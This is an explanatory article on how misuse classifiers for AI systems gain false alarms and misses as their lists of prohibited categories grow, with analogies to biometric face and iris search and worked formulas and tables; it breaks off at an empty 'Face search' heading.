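# How misuse classifiers degrade as the list of prohibited categories grows

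## What misuse classifiers do, and how they resemble a face search

A misuse classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that decides whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, falls into a prohibited category. It is separate from the assistant it protects, so a company can update it without retraining the assistant. It works from a category list, which is the set of prohibited kinds of content the company wants it to detect, such as weapons, fraud or self-harm. These lists have grown from six categories in the guard model Meta released in December 2023 to fourteen in version 3 of that model and nearly thirty in some classifiers from 2026.

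A longer list of prohibited categories lets a misuse classifier catch more kinds of harm, but it may also give the classifier more chances to flag something harmless. The main question here is how fast that error grows with the list. Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by face, iris or fingerprint, has a similar problem and decades of measurements on it. A police force that compares a photograph with a database of faces needs to know how errors change as the database grows, and what happens when the person in the photograph isn't in it. Applying those results to misuse classifiers is an inference that rests partly on arithmetic that holds for any list of checks and partly on how alike the two tasks are.

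### Inputs, outputs and errors

Meta's Llama Guard is a convenient example because its design is public. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model receives a numbered list of categories with a plain description of what is and isn't allowed under each, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. The model then generates "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a model card for the later version, developers can use the probability of the first generated token (a word or piece of a word) as the score for "unsafe" and compare it with a threshold.

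A classifier can sit before the assistant, after it, or in both places. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes one that sees only the request. It gives its verdict before the assistant answers, and the operator can then allow the request, block it, log it, route it elsewhere or escalate it for review. A classifier placed after the assistant can read the answer alongside the request, which matters because an answer that looks harmless alone may still help with something prohibited. Version 4 of Llama Guard filters both inputs and outputs, in text and images, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*. The same list of categories can be used in both positions. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, uses one set for harmful requests and harmful responses.

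A misuse classifier can miss a prohibited message or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of prohibited messages that it does not flag. When the list has more than one category, there are two kinds of false-alarm rate. The per-category rate is the share of harmless messages flagged under a particular category. The overall rate, which is the one users notice, is the share flagged under at least one category. If a harmless question about kitchen knives is flagged under both "weapons" and "violence", it counts in the rate for each category but only once in the overall rate.

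Both error rates depend on which messages the classifier is tested on. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that its classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 conversations drawn at random from the company's chat service, or about 19 conversations. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), sets classifiers that judge the whole exchange to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses 9.5% of harmful ones, averaged over seven benchmarks. HaloGuard's higher rate of wrongly flagged prompts doesn't establish that it is the worse classifier, because benchmarks of this kind deliberately include harmless prompts close to the boundary with harmful ones, which are rare in ordinary conversation. The figures from real chats also count every refusal, justified or not.

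### How long the lists are

The third version of Llama Guard classifies messages using 14 hazard categories, from violent crimes (S1) to code interpreter abuse (S14), according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*. The categories come from MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI benchmarks. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard has 22 categories, according to the companion page *Nemotron Content Safety*. The longest of the widely cited lists come from Chinese companies. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, has 28 categories. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, has 27, including one for "No risk", and more than 80 finer risk types.

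These counts depend on how finely the categories are divided. SingGuard's list has seven broad headings but over eighty fine ones. HaloGuard has 29 harmful policies, but its developers generated training data from 2,940 subcategories, some of them harmless. *TRACE* (2026), another benchmark, notes that Google's ShieldGemma detects only four kinds of content. One of the four is "dangerous content", which is so broad that ShieldGemma may prohibit more than a seventh of what YuFeng-XGuard prohibits.

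In Mozilla.ai's figures for XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, the 14-category Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.8% and the 22-category Nemotron guard 26%. On OR-Bench, another test of excessive caution, the rates were 12.6% and 67.4%. These figures do not isolate the effect of list length, because the two models also differ in their underlying language model, their training data and what their makers consider harmful, and any of these could produce such a gap. Isolating that effect would require lengthening one classifier's list while holding the rest of the system fixed.

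### Three designs

The effect of a longer list on errors also depends on how the classifier uses the list. The easiest design to reason about has a separate detector for each category and combines them with "or", so the system flags a message if any detector does. OpenAI's moderation service comes close to this. It is a single model, but in 2023 it returned a probability and a yes-or-no label for each of eleven categories, plus an overall label. To compare services of this kind with their own model, Inan and colleagues used the highest category score as the message's score. If all categories share one threshold, this is equivalent to "or", because the highest score passes the threshold exactly when at least one score does.

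If the operator adds a detector and leaves the others unchanged, the system still flags everything it flagged before. Adding a detector therefore cannot lower the overall false-alarm rate or raise the miss rate for content that was already prohibited.

A single yes-or-no classifier trained on all categories together offers no such guarantee. HaloGuard is one example. Its developers wrote out their policies and, for each one, had language models generate harmful prompts and harmless ones on the same topic. They trained one model on part of the roughly 1.26 million resulting examples and kept the rest for evaluation and testing. The model also names a policy, but its verdict doesn't come from combining 29 separate alarms. The method follows Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, whose training data also comes from a written "constitution" of permitted and restricted content. To add a category,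 the developer generates new examples and retrains, which may move the boundary between safe and unsafe everywhere, so false alarms under the old categories could fall as well as rise.

A policy-reading classifier receives the rules as text with each message and judges the message by them. To train Llama Guard, an early example, to follow the list it was given, Inan and colleagues removed random categories that a training example didn't violate. In other examples, they removed the violated categories and changed the correct answer to "safe". More recent systems give the operator more control over the rules. OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard judges content by whatever policy the user supplies, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) accepts a custom policy in place of the standard list. Operators can add a category by editing the text, without retraining the model, but only testing can show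 whether it applies thirty rules as well as six.

Real systems mix these designs. SingGuard takes its rules as text, but it has a mode that checks the message against each category's rules separately, so that no rule can influence the judgment on another. If an operator uses that mode and blocks a message on any hit, the system works like separate detectors joined by "or".

### Three ways a list grows

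The number of entries in a list is a poor guide to how much it prohibits, because developers can lengthen the list in different ways.

Splitting divides an existing category into finer ones. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) collects the definitions from OpenAI's list, which has one entry for hate and another, "hate/threatening", for hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the group. Everything under the narrower entry also falls under the broader one. Categories can also be merged. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories so that each keeps enough training examples. This shortens the list by five entries but need not permit anything that was previously prohibited.

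Widening a category makes it prohibit more without lengthening the list. For example, the harmful advice category in the same seven-category scheme covers all of the MLCommons hazard "Specialized Advice" and adds harms from advice that the MLCommons standard leaves out.

The remaining way to lengthen a list is to add a new subject. OpenAI's list now has an "illicit" category, for advice or instruction on committing illicit acts, which was not among its eleven categories in 2023. Other additions are pending, since the seven-category scheme leaves out elections and disinformation until that part of the MLCommons standard is settled.

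YuFeng-XGuard's training data includes rule changes that add, expand or narrow a category, but none that split one. Splitting a category would not by itself change which messages should be flagged, but it could change the classifier's errors. The two new detectors will not flag exactly the same messages as the one they replace, and any harmless messages that only the new ones flag are new false alarms. If the new category sits inside one that stays on the list, as "hate/threatening" sits inside "hate", there should be few new false alarms, because the broader detector would usually have flagged the same messages anyway. This is an inference from the design, not a measurement.

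### Verification, identification and their counterparts

Biometric verification is a one-to-one comparison. When a traveller presents a passport, for example, software compares the live face with the passport photograph, computes a similarity score and accepts the match if the score reaches a threshold. Identification is a one-to-many comparison of a new sample, the probe, with everyone enrolled in a database, the gallery. Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, argues that identification is vastly more demanding because each enrolled person is another opportunity for a false match.

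A search is mated if the person is in the gallery and non-mated otherwise. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of mated searches that fail to return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return anyone above the threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives an example of both. The laboratory tested the face software behind Britain's Police National Database with 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches against about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the mated searches, but software used that way also returns a candidate for people who aren't enrolled. With the threshold at 0.9, it returned no one in the non-mated searches, so FPIR was zero, but it returned the right person in only 91.9% of mated searches.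 FNIR rose from about 0.1% to 8.1%.

A misuse classifier with a single category does something like verification, while one with 26 categories does something like identification. The terms correspond as follows.

| Face search | Safety filtering |
|---|---|
| Probe: the new photograph | The request, answer or exchange under review |
| Gallery: the enrolled people | The category list |
| Comparing the probe with one enrolled person | Checking the message against one category |
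| Mated search: the person is enrolled | A message that falls under a listed category |
| Non-mated search: the person is not enrolled | A message that falls under none |
| False match rate, per comparison | Per-category false-alarm rate |
| FPIR, per search | Overall false-alarm rate |
| FNIR | Miss rate |
| A human examiner reviews the candidates | A moderator reviews flagged messages |
| The threshold alone decides | The system blocks automatically |

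The row for non-mated searches hides a complication, since a message can be harmful and still fall under no category on the list.

In biometrics, the false positive rate per search can be far higher than the rate per comparison. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), a report of the US standards institute NIST, gives an example with 331,201 searches for people who are not in a gallery of 12 million. If 0.25% of those searches give a false positive, that makes about 828 errors. But the searches involve almost 4 trillion comparisons, so the false match rate per comparison is about 1 in 5 billion. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka caution that this calculation is strictly meaningful only if the software makes a separate comparison with each enrolled person, which some software does not do. The same caution applies to misuse classifiers, because the calculation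 fits separate detectors well but not a single classifier trained on everything at once.

### Where the comparison is weak

The most obvious difference is size. Category lists have tens of entries, while the British test had 180,000 images in its gallery, a NIST fingerprint test enrolled about 1.6 million people who were not the targets of the searches, and Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, presents current results for 12 million faces. Error curves measured over millions of faces therefore can't serve as forecasts for a list that grows from 14 categories to 26. The mechanism might carry over, but that needs checking on lists of tens of categories.

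Unlike a person, a misuse category also covers a range of content, and people can disagree about where that range ends. Face-search software can be wrong about whether two photographs show the same man, but there is a correct answer. Whether a question about malware falls under "cyber" depends on where somebody drew the line, and HaloGuard's developers point out that the same topic can be abusive or defensive. Categories overlap too. In the original Llama Guard list, "criminal planning" covers only content that fits none of the other five categories, a rule Meta needed because so much content would otherwise fit two.

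A list of prohibited categories can grow by splitting or widening existing categories, whereas a face gallery grows by adding entries. Splitting has a rough counterpart in a gallery. The 180,000 images in the British test showed about 116,000 people, so many entries were extra photographs of someone already enrolled. Widening has no good counterpart, because a gallery entry doesn't expand to cover other people.

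A misuse classifier that flags a bomb-making request as "violence" instead of "weapons" has usually done its job, whereas a face search that returns the wrong person has failed, even if the right person was in the gallery. Inan and colleagues ignored the named category when they scored other companies' services, so confusing two prohibited categories did not count as an error. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, the company's 22-category guard doesn't name a category and only labels the prompt and the response as "harmful" or "unharmful".

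Choosing the wrong category matters when the response depends on the category. YuFeng-XGuard lets the operator set a different threshold for each category, and blocks a message only if the model's confidence reaches the threshold for the category it assigned. Suppose the operator sets 0.5 for malicious code and 0.8 for bypassing access controls. The system blocks a message that the model labels malicious code with a confidence of 0.6, but allows the same message if the model labels it bypassing access controls with the same confidence.

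## How false alarms add up across categories

When each category has its own detector and any one of them can flag an input, each new category adds another chance of a false alarm. A formula from biometrics describes how these chances accumulate, and it also applies to safety detectors if their errors are independent.

### The accumulation formula

Daugman derives the formula for a search in which the person is not in the database. Let P_1 be the probability of a false accept when the software compares this person with one enrolled person. The comparison then goes right with probability 1 − P_1. In a database of N people it has to go right N times, and if the comparisons are independent, the probability of that is (1 − P_1)^N. In every other case there is at least one false accept, so the probability of one or more is

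P_N = 1 − (1 − P_1)^N

In Daugman's example, a verifier with a false accept rate of 0.1% makes at least one false accept in 18% of searches of 200 people, 86% of searches of 2,000 and practically every search of 10,000.

When N × P_1 is small, P_N is nearly equal to it. Daugman and Downing (2015), in *Searching for doppelgängers*, add that the square of N × P_1 must be small too. With 200 people, this approximation gives 20%, a little above the true 18%, but with 2,000 it gives 200%, which can't be a probability. They use the same formula for a search that stops at the first match. By the same reasoning, an operator who checks categories one at a time and stops at the first alarm saves some computing but has the same overall false-alarm rate as one who checks the whole list.

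Suppose a misuse classifier has an independent detector for each category, and each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages (P_1). With 14 categories (N), the length of Llama Guard 3's list, the overall false-alarm rate (P_N) is 1.4%. With 22 categories, as in NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, it is 2.2%, and with 80, roughly the number of SingGuard's finer risk types, it is 7.7%. These rates are calculated for a hypothetical system, and none of the three real models is simply a set of independent detectors. The longest list has 5.7 times as many categories as the shortest and 5.5 times the false alarms, so growth is close to proportional in this range.

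If the categories have different false alarm rates, the formula instead multiplies together each detector's own probability of not raising a false alarm. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* does the same for groups of people with different false match rates. The calculation also assumes that thresholds stay fixed as categories are added. Iris systems tighten their thresholds slightly as the database grows, and *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* gives this as the reason they can search huge databases.

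### Rare harms and the share of correct alarms

Even with an overall false alarm rate of 1.4%, most of the alarms a moderator has to review come from harmless messages, because harmful messages are rare. The relevant figure for the moderator is precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and the system catches 90% of those. Out of a million messages, 1,000 are harmful and the system flags 900 of them. The other 999,000 are harmless, and the overall false-alarm rate determines how many of those it also flags.

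| Categories, at 0.1% each | Overall false-alarm rate | False alarms per million messages | Correct alarms per million messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
| 14 | 1.4% | 13,900 | 900 | 6.1% |
| 22 | 2.2% | 21,700 | 900 | 4.0% |
| 80 | 7.7% | 76,800 | 900 | 1.2% |

With 14 categories, the moderator reads about 16 alarms to find one harmful message, and with 80 categories, about 86. Better detection would hardly help. If the 80-category system caught all 1,000 harmful messages instead of 900, precision would rise to only 1.3%.

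The table keeps the harmful share at one in 1,000 as the list grows. That is reasonable if the list grows by splitting existing categories or adding subjects that users rarely raise. It is too pessimistic if each new category brings in as many harmful messages as each of the original 14. With 80 categories, 5.7 messages in 1,000 would then be harmful, and precision would stay at about 6%. So a new category's effect on precision depends on how often users ask for that content, as well as how often its detector is wrong.

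### When alarms overlap

The formula's weak point is its assumption that detectors raise false alarms independently. A novelist's harmless question about poisoning a character could easily set off several detectors. It counts only once in the overall false alarm rate, so overlapping alarms make that rate lower than the formula's prediction.

However much the detectors' false alarms overlap, the overall false alarm rate is at least that of the detector with the highest rate, because every harmless message that detector flags counts towards the total. It is at most the sum of all the rates, since the sum counts a message once for each detector it sets off. The overall rate equals the sum only if no harmless message sets off more than one detector. For 80 detectors at 0.1% each, the overall rate is between 0.1% and 8%.

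The formula's 7.7% is near the top of that range. It can underestimate the rate for such a system by at most 0.3 percentage points, but it can overestimate it by up to a factor of 77. An operator who knows only the per-category rates can therefore treat the formula's result as close to a worst case.

Statisticians face the same choice when they run several alarms at once. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a monitor that can run two alarms in parallel to detect when the messages reaching a safety classifier have changed. To hold the overall false alarm rate at a chosen level, the monitor can use the Šidák correction, which is the accumulation formula solved for P_1 and holds if the alarms are independent. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the chosen level by the number of alarms, holds under any dependence. With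 two alarms and a chosen level of 5%, Šidák allows each alarm a rate of 2.53% and Bonferroni allows 2.5%, so the choice between them matters little at small rates.

Researchers in biometrics have tested the independence assumption directly, and it failed. Tulyakov and Govindaraju (2012), in *Predicting Performance in Large-Scale Identification Systems by Score Resampling*, used scores from two face matchers and from fingerprint searches on the left and right index fingers. They shuffled the wrong people's scores between searches, which kept the overall distribution of scores but broke any link between scores from the same search. If the scores were independent, this should have changed almost nothing. But the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell from 81.1% to 73.8% for one face matcher, from 77.4% to 66.9% for the other, and by 3.5 and 4.6 points for the two fingerprint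 sets.

Tulyakov and Govindaraju's explanation is that scores within a search rise and fall together. This can happen because of the image's quality, the number of enrolled people who resemble the person, or the way the software calculates its scores. Their test doesn't measure false alarms, though, because everyone they searched for was enrolled. They also attribute the drop to a link between the right person's score and the wrong people's scores, which can't arise when the right person is absent. The test is good evidence that scores are dependent, but it doesn't show how much the dependence lowers the false-alarm rate.

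### The effective number of categories

Overlap can be expressed as the number of independent detectors that would produce the same overall rate. The idea has a precedent in iris recognition, where the software turns each iris into a 2,048-bit code and compares two codes bit by bit. For two different eyes, each bit is about as likely to agree as to disagree, but neighbouring bits are correlated. In *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes*, Daugman attributes this correlation to features that run across the iris, especially outwards from the pupil, and to the filters that produce the code.

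A set of correlated coin tosses behaves like a smaller set of independent ones. If all 2,048 bits in an iris code were independent, the share of bits that differ between two irises would be very close to one half in nearly every comparison. Daugman (2004), in *How Iris Recognition Works*, compared 9.1 million pairs of different irises and found that the share varied almost three times as much as it would if the bits were independent. It varied as much as the share of heads in runs of 249 independent tosses, so the 2,048 bits are equivalent to about 249 independent ones.

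The same calculation works for a category list. If 80 detectors with false-alarm rates of 0.1% each had an overall rate of 2%, about 20 independent detectors would produce the same overall rate, so the effective number of categories would be about 20. (The exact formula is ln(1 − P_N) / ln(1 − P_1), but dividing the overall rate by the per-category rate is close enough when both are small.) This borrows only Daugman's idea. His figure of 249 refers to bits within one comparison, not people in a database, and he inferred it from the spread of scores rather than from a count of false alarms.

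Measured this way, a list's effective length can grow more slowly than the number of categories on it. A detector that flags only messages other detectors already flag adds nothing to the effective length, while a detector for an unrelated subject adds nearly a full category. An operator can find the effective length by running every detector on the same harmless messages and counting the messages that at least one detector flags.

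A Polish report, *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), comes close to such a measurement. It tested a classifier that scores hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm separately. On 851 posts from a cyberbullying test, the hate detector alone flagged 10.2% of those labelled harmless. When an alarm from any of the five detectors counted, the figure was 10.9%. For Bielik Guard, another Polish classifier with the same five categories, the figure rose from 8.7% to 13.1%. Adding the other four detectors therefore increased false alarms only slightly for the first classifier, but by about half for the second. Calculating an effective number would require knowing whether the extra detectors rarely fired or mostly fired on posts the hate detector had already flagged, which these figures don't show.

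On a second test, HateCheck-PL, Baszta's false alarm rate rose from 33.4% with the hate detector alone to 57.8% with all five detectors. Much of that rise may not be error. HateCheck consists of hateful sentences and harmless near-misses, and it labels only hate, so profanity with no target counts as harmless. The hate detector correctly ignored 93% of those profane sentences, but at least one of the five detectors flagged 96% of them, which is correct if vulgarity is a prohibited category. Adding a category changes which messages are harmless, but a test with labels for only one category still counts the newly prohibited messages as harmless.

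### Classifiers with a single verdict

A single yes-or-no classifier trained on all categories together gives each message one score and compares it with one threshold. A harmless message therefore has one chance to be flagged, however many policies went into the training data, and the false alarm rate doesn't have to follow the formula. After adding a category and retraining, the developer can reset the threshold so that the classifier flags the same share of harmless traffic as before. Anthropic set the threshold of its newer constitutional classifiers this way, using real chats. The added category may still make the task harder, but the classifier can then miss more harmful messages instead of raising more false alarms.

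Some of these models also assign a category after they have reached their verdict. If every flagged message gets exactly one category, the formula doesn't apply to the per-category false alarm rates, because they are shares of a total that the verdict has already fixed. Splitting the "fraud" label in two would divide its false alarms between the new labels without adding any.

Some face recognition software also departs from the formula. According to NIST, a significant minority of search algorithms don't make a separate comparison with each enrolled person. Some of these stabilise the highest scores that strangers receive, so that the false positive rate stays constant as the gallery grows, and NIST concludes that only running actual searches can establish their error rates. This shows that a longer list of candidates need not mean more false alarms, though it doesn't show that any misuse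 classifier achieves the same.

### Narrow and broad guard models on Polish traffic

In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) compared several guard models on 3,000 random prompts that users had sent to Polish language models. They ran each guard model with its default threshold and its own category list, and counted a prompt as flagged if the model placed it in any prohibited category. For the smaller version of Bielik Guard, 77.7% of alarms were correct, compared with 11.4% for the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The alarm counts below follow from the percentages they report.

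| Model | Prohibited categories | Alarms | Correct alarms | Precision | False alarms, as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 5 | 85 | 66 | 77.7% | 0.6% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 14 | 206 | 65 | 31.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14 | 323 | 44 | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9 | 581 | 66 | 11.4% | 17.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 14 | 537 | 42 | 7.8% | 16.5% |

A model with more categories prohibits more, so a judge with a narrower list would count many of its alarms as false even when they were correct under the model's own policy. To avoid this, Wróbel and colleagues had two annotators judge each flagged prompt separately under each model's own definitions, and a third settled disagreements. Of Qwen3Guard's 581 alarms, 515 were wrong even under its own list. It also found no more prohibited prompts under its nine categories than Bielik Guard found under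 five.

False alarm rates also don't follow the length of the list. Qwen3Guard has nine categories and the most false alarms. Three models have 14 categories, and their rates run from 4.7% to 16.5%, although two of them are versions of the same model. Under the accumulation formula, length could explain little of the gap. Bielik Guard's overall rate corresponds to about 0.13% per category. At that rate, nine independent detectors would produce false alarms on 1.1% of prompts, and 14 would on 1.8%. Qwen3Guard's actual rate is 15 times the formula's result for nine categories.

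Other causes could explain the difference at least as well. Bielik Guard was trained on Polish texts, including some real prompts, rated by more than 1,500 volunteers. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard are multilingual, and Wróbel and colleagues think they are poorly calibrated on Polish. HerBERT-PL-Guard is as small as Bielik Guard and built for Polish, but its training data includes translations. Thresholds also affect the number of false alarms. An earlier version of Bielik Guard flagged too many texts about crime, and correcting the threshold for that one category reduced its false alarms from 36 to 19 without changing the list of categories, though it also lost eight correct alarms.

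Wróbel and colleagues still attribute part of the gap to differences in what each list defines as unsafe, but they can't say how much. Even with separate judgments, a model with vague or difficult categories has a harder task than one with five clear ones. The researchers annotated only prompts that at least one model had flagged, so nobody knows how many harmful prompts each model missed.

Bielik Guard's results also show how much the choice of test messages matters. On a test set that its developers had filtered to contain dangerous subjects, the smaller model had an average false-alarm rate of about 3.3% per category. Five independent detectors at that rate would give an overall rate of about 15%, but the measured rate on real prompts was 0.6%. The gap is probably because ordinary prompts are much easier to recognise as harmless, although the two results also come from different training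 runs of the model. Overlap between the categories' false alarms can't explain it, because the overall rate on a set of harmless messages can't be lower than the highest single-category rate on that set. A per-category rate from a benchmark of difficult cases is therefore a poor input to the formula for predicting false alarms in ordinary use.

Górski and colleagues compare the 77.7% and 11.4% figures with results from their own tests on public benchmarks, where the ranking changes. On PolyGuard-PL, a set of 1,725 prompts translated into Polish, Qwen3Guard scored 0.77 on F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful prompts caught, and Bielik Guard scored 0.48. Bielik Guard also had more false alarms, flagging 19.7% of harmless prompts compared with 8.5% for Qwen3Guard. Górski and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to harmful prompts being much rarer in real traffic, where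 they make up a few percent at most, than in PolyGuard-PL, where they make up 43.7%.

Rarity has a large effect on precision. Qwen3Guard's results on PolyGuard-PL imply that it caught about 69% of the harmful prompts and that about 86% of its alarms were correct. If only 3% of prompts were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, the share of correct alarms would fall to about 20%. But rarity doesn't explain why Bielik Guard did so much better on the 3,000 real prompts, because both models received the same ones. It only magnified an existing difference in false alarms. The models' false-alarm rates rank in the opposite order on PolyGuard-PL, which suggests that the kind of prompt and each test's definition of harm also matter.

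On the public benchmarks, some of a broad model's false alarms may be correct under its own policy. Górski and colleagues scored every model against the benchmark's labels, but they note that Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard have categories, such as privacy and elections, with no equivalent among the five Polish categories. If a prompt violates one of those extra categories and the benchmark labels it harmless, the alarm counts as false even though the model followed its own policy. They therefore treat the false-alarm rates they measured for such models as upper limits.

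## What it costs to keep false alarms constant

When a longer category list produces more false alarms, the operator can bring the overall false-alarm rate back to where it was by raising the thresholds, the scores at which each detector flags a message. But the detectors will then miss prohibited messages that score between the old and new thresholds.

In Grother's example of a fairly short list, a casino compares 10,000 visitors a day with a book of 500 known cheats, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. About one visitor in 2,000 causes a false alarm, or five a day. If the book grew to 5,000 cheats, there would be about fifty a day. According to Grother, the typical remedy is a higher threshold. Raising it until only one comparison in ten million gave a false match would bring the number back to five, but the software would miss some of the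 cheats it had caught before.

How many more genuine matches the system misses depends largely on how common very high scores are among innocent visitors. If such scores are extremely rare, a small increase in the threshold removes most false alarms, but if they are more common, the threshold has to rise further and more genuine matches fall below it. The same holds for a misuse classifier with a separate detector for each category, with harmless messages in place of innocent visitors.

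### A model with normally distributed scores

Suppose that in each category the scores of harmless messages follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of messages that belong to the category follow the same distribution, shifted up to a higher mean. The separation, d, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, and it measures how well the detector distinguishes the two kinds of message.

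The operator allows an overall false-alarm rate of 1% and splits it equally, so with N categories each detector may wrongly flag 1%/N of harmless messages. That fixes the threshold t, and the miss rate is the share of prohibited messages that score below it:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.01/N)

miss rate = Φ(t − d)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The calculation ignores the small chance that a detector for some other category flags the message instead.

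| Categories | False alarms allowed per category | Threshold | Misses, separation of 4 | Misses, separation of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 14 | 0.071% | 3.19 | 21% | 0.25% |
| 22 | 0.045% | 3.32 | 25% | 0.37% |
| 80 | 0.0125% | 3.66 | 37% | 0.97% |

With 80 categories, each detector may raise only one eightieth as many false alarms as a single detector could. The threshold rises by just 1.3 standard deviations, because the tail of a normal distribution falls off quickly. With a separation of 4, this moves the threshold from the lower edge of the prohibited messages' scores almost to the middle. With a separation of 6, the threshold stays well below most of those scores, and misses remain under 1%.

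If the operator left the threshold at 2.33, the miss rate would stay at 4.7%, but 80 independent detectors would together wrongly flag 55% of harmless messages. The operator therefore has to raise the threshold in this example, which increases the miss rate.

Each new category adds fewer misses as the list grows. At a separation of 4, going from one category to 14 raises the miss rate by about 16 percentage points, and the next 16 points take another 66 categories. The extra misses occur in the old categories as well as the new ones. A weapons detector that shares its false-alarm allowance with 79 others misses more requests about weapons than it did when it shared with 13, even though the detector and the requests are the same.

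Misses would rise less if the categories' false alarms overlapped. If 80 detectors together raised only as many false alarms as 20 independent ones, the operator could allow each a false alarm rate of about 0.05% instead of 0.0125%, and misses at a separation of 4 would be 24% instead of 37%. A better detector would also help. To keep misses at 4.7% without raising more false alarms, the separation would have to rise from 4 to about 4.9 with 14 categories and 5.3 with 80, an increase of about a third.

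These results come from a model that assumes normally distributed scores, and the scores of real misuse classifiers may not be normally distributed. Real classifiers do show the same trade-off. For example, Bielik Guard's corrected threshold for crime removed some correct alarms along with the false ones. But that is a single change to one category, so it provides little evidence about the shape of the tail. Biometrics researchers have measured tails much better, and the tails differ a great deal between irises and faces.

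### Iris search

Iris recognition is close to the best case. The software declares a match if the Hamming distance (the share of bits that differ between two iris codes) is below a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* gives the odds that two different irises match by chance.

| Threshold (Hamming distance) | Comparisons per false match | Reduction from the row above |
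|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 4 million | – |
| 0.32 | 26 million | 6.5-fold |
| 0.31 | 185 million | 7.1-fold |
| 0.30 | 1.5 billion | 8.1-fold |
| 0.29 | 13 billion | 8.7-fold |

Lowering the threshold by 0.04 cuts false matches by a factor of more than 3,000, and each step of 0.01 cuts them by a larger factor than the one before. A binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, behaves this way. It has much the same shape as the normal distribution in the model above.

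Daugman used a database from the United Arab Emirates to test whether the tail keeps falling this way. The country has checked arriving foreigners against a watch-list since 2001, and by June 2005 the list held both irises of about 316,250 people of 152 nationalities. Comparing every pair of these 632,500 irises gave just over 200 billion distances. The binomial curve fitted them very closely, and the smallest distance between two different irises was about 0.26.

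Because people tilt their heads, iris software has to compare each pair at several rotations and keep the best result, which gives strangers more chances to match. Daugman calculated the effect of seven rotations with the accumulation formula, treating each as another independent comparison, and the result again fitted the 200 billion measured scores. He also cites a test of 1.7 billion comparisons for the US Department of Homeland Security, in which the closest pair of different irises scored about 0.28. This agrees with his own result, because a smaller sample should have less extreme scores.

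Daugman's rule for choosing a threshold is to multiply the number of enrolled irises by the number of searches expected in a given period, then look up the threshold at which that many comparisons carry an acceptable risk of a false match. Suppose an agency has enrolled a million irises and runs 1,000 searches a day, or a billion comparisons a day. By the odds in the table above, a threshold of 0.30 would give one false match about every day and a half, and 0.29 would give one about every 13 days. If the database grew tenfold, lowering the threshold by about another 0.01 would restore the old rate.

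His largest example is a check for duplicate identities among the 60 million people of the United Kingdom, which needs about 10¹⁵ comparisons. Daugman sets the threshold at 0.22 for this check, compared with about 0.32 for checking one person's claimed identity. He expected the software to miss fewer than 1% of genuine matches even at 0.22, with good cameras and cooperative subjects. His false-match estimate is an extrapolation, since no two different irises in his data came closer than about 0.26. But the system in the Emirates was already making about 7.2 billion comparisons on a typical day, and the police in Abu Dhabi reported that other data had eventually confirmed every match.

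Most of the remaining misses in iris search come from bad images. NIST's *IREX 10*, an ongoing test of iris software with 500,000 people enrolled, found that discarding the worst 1% of searches by image quality could reduce misses by almost 20%. NIST presumes the people in those images were blinking, moving or looking away. A very strict threshold can still keep most genuine matches if they score far from it, but a poor image of the correct eye can look much like an image of a stranger's.

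We probably can't assume that a misuse classifier's scores have a tail like this. Daugman could predict the tail from theory because an iris code is a long series of nearly random bits and two people's codes are statistically independent. Harmless messages share words and subjects with prohibited ones, so a harmless message won't necessarily score low.

The tail is also much harder to measure for messages. Daugman got 200 billion comparisons between strangers from 632,500 irises, because each iris could be compared with all the others. A harmless message gives only one score per category. With 80 categories and an overall false-alarm limit of 1%, each detector may wrongly flag at most one harmless message in 8,000, so an operator who wants to see 100 false alarms from one detector needs about 800,000 messages known to be harmless.

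### Face search

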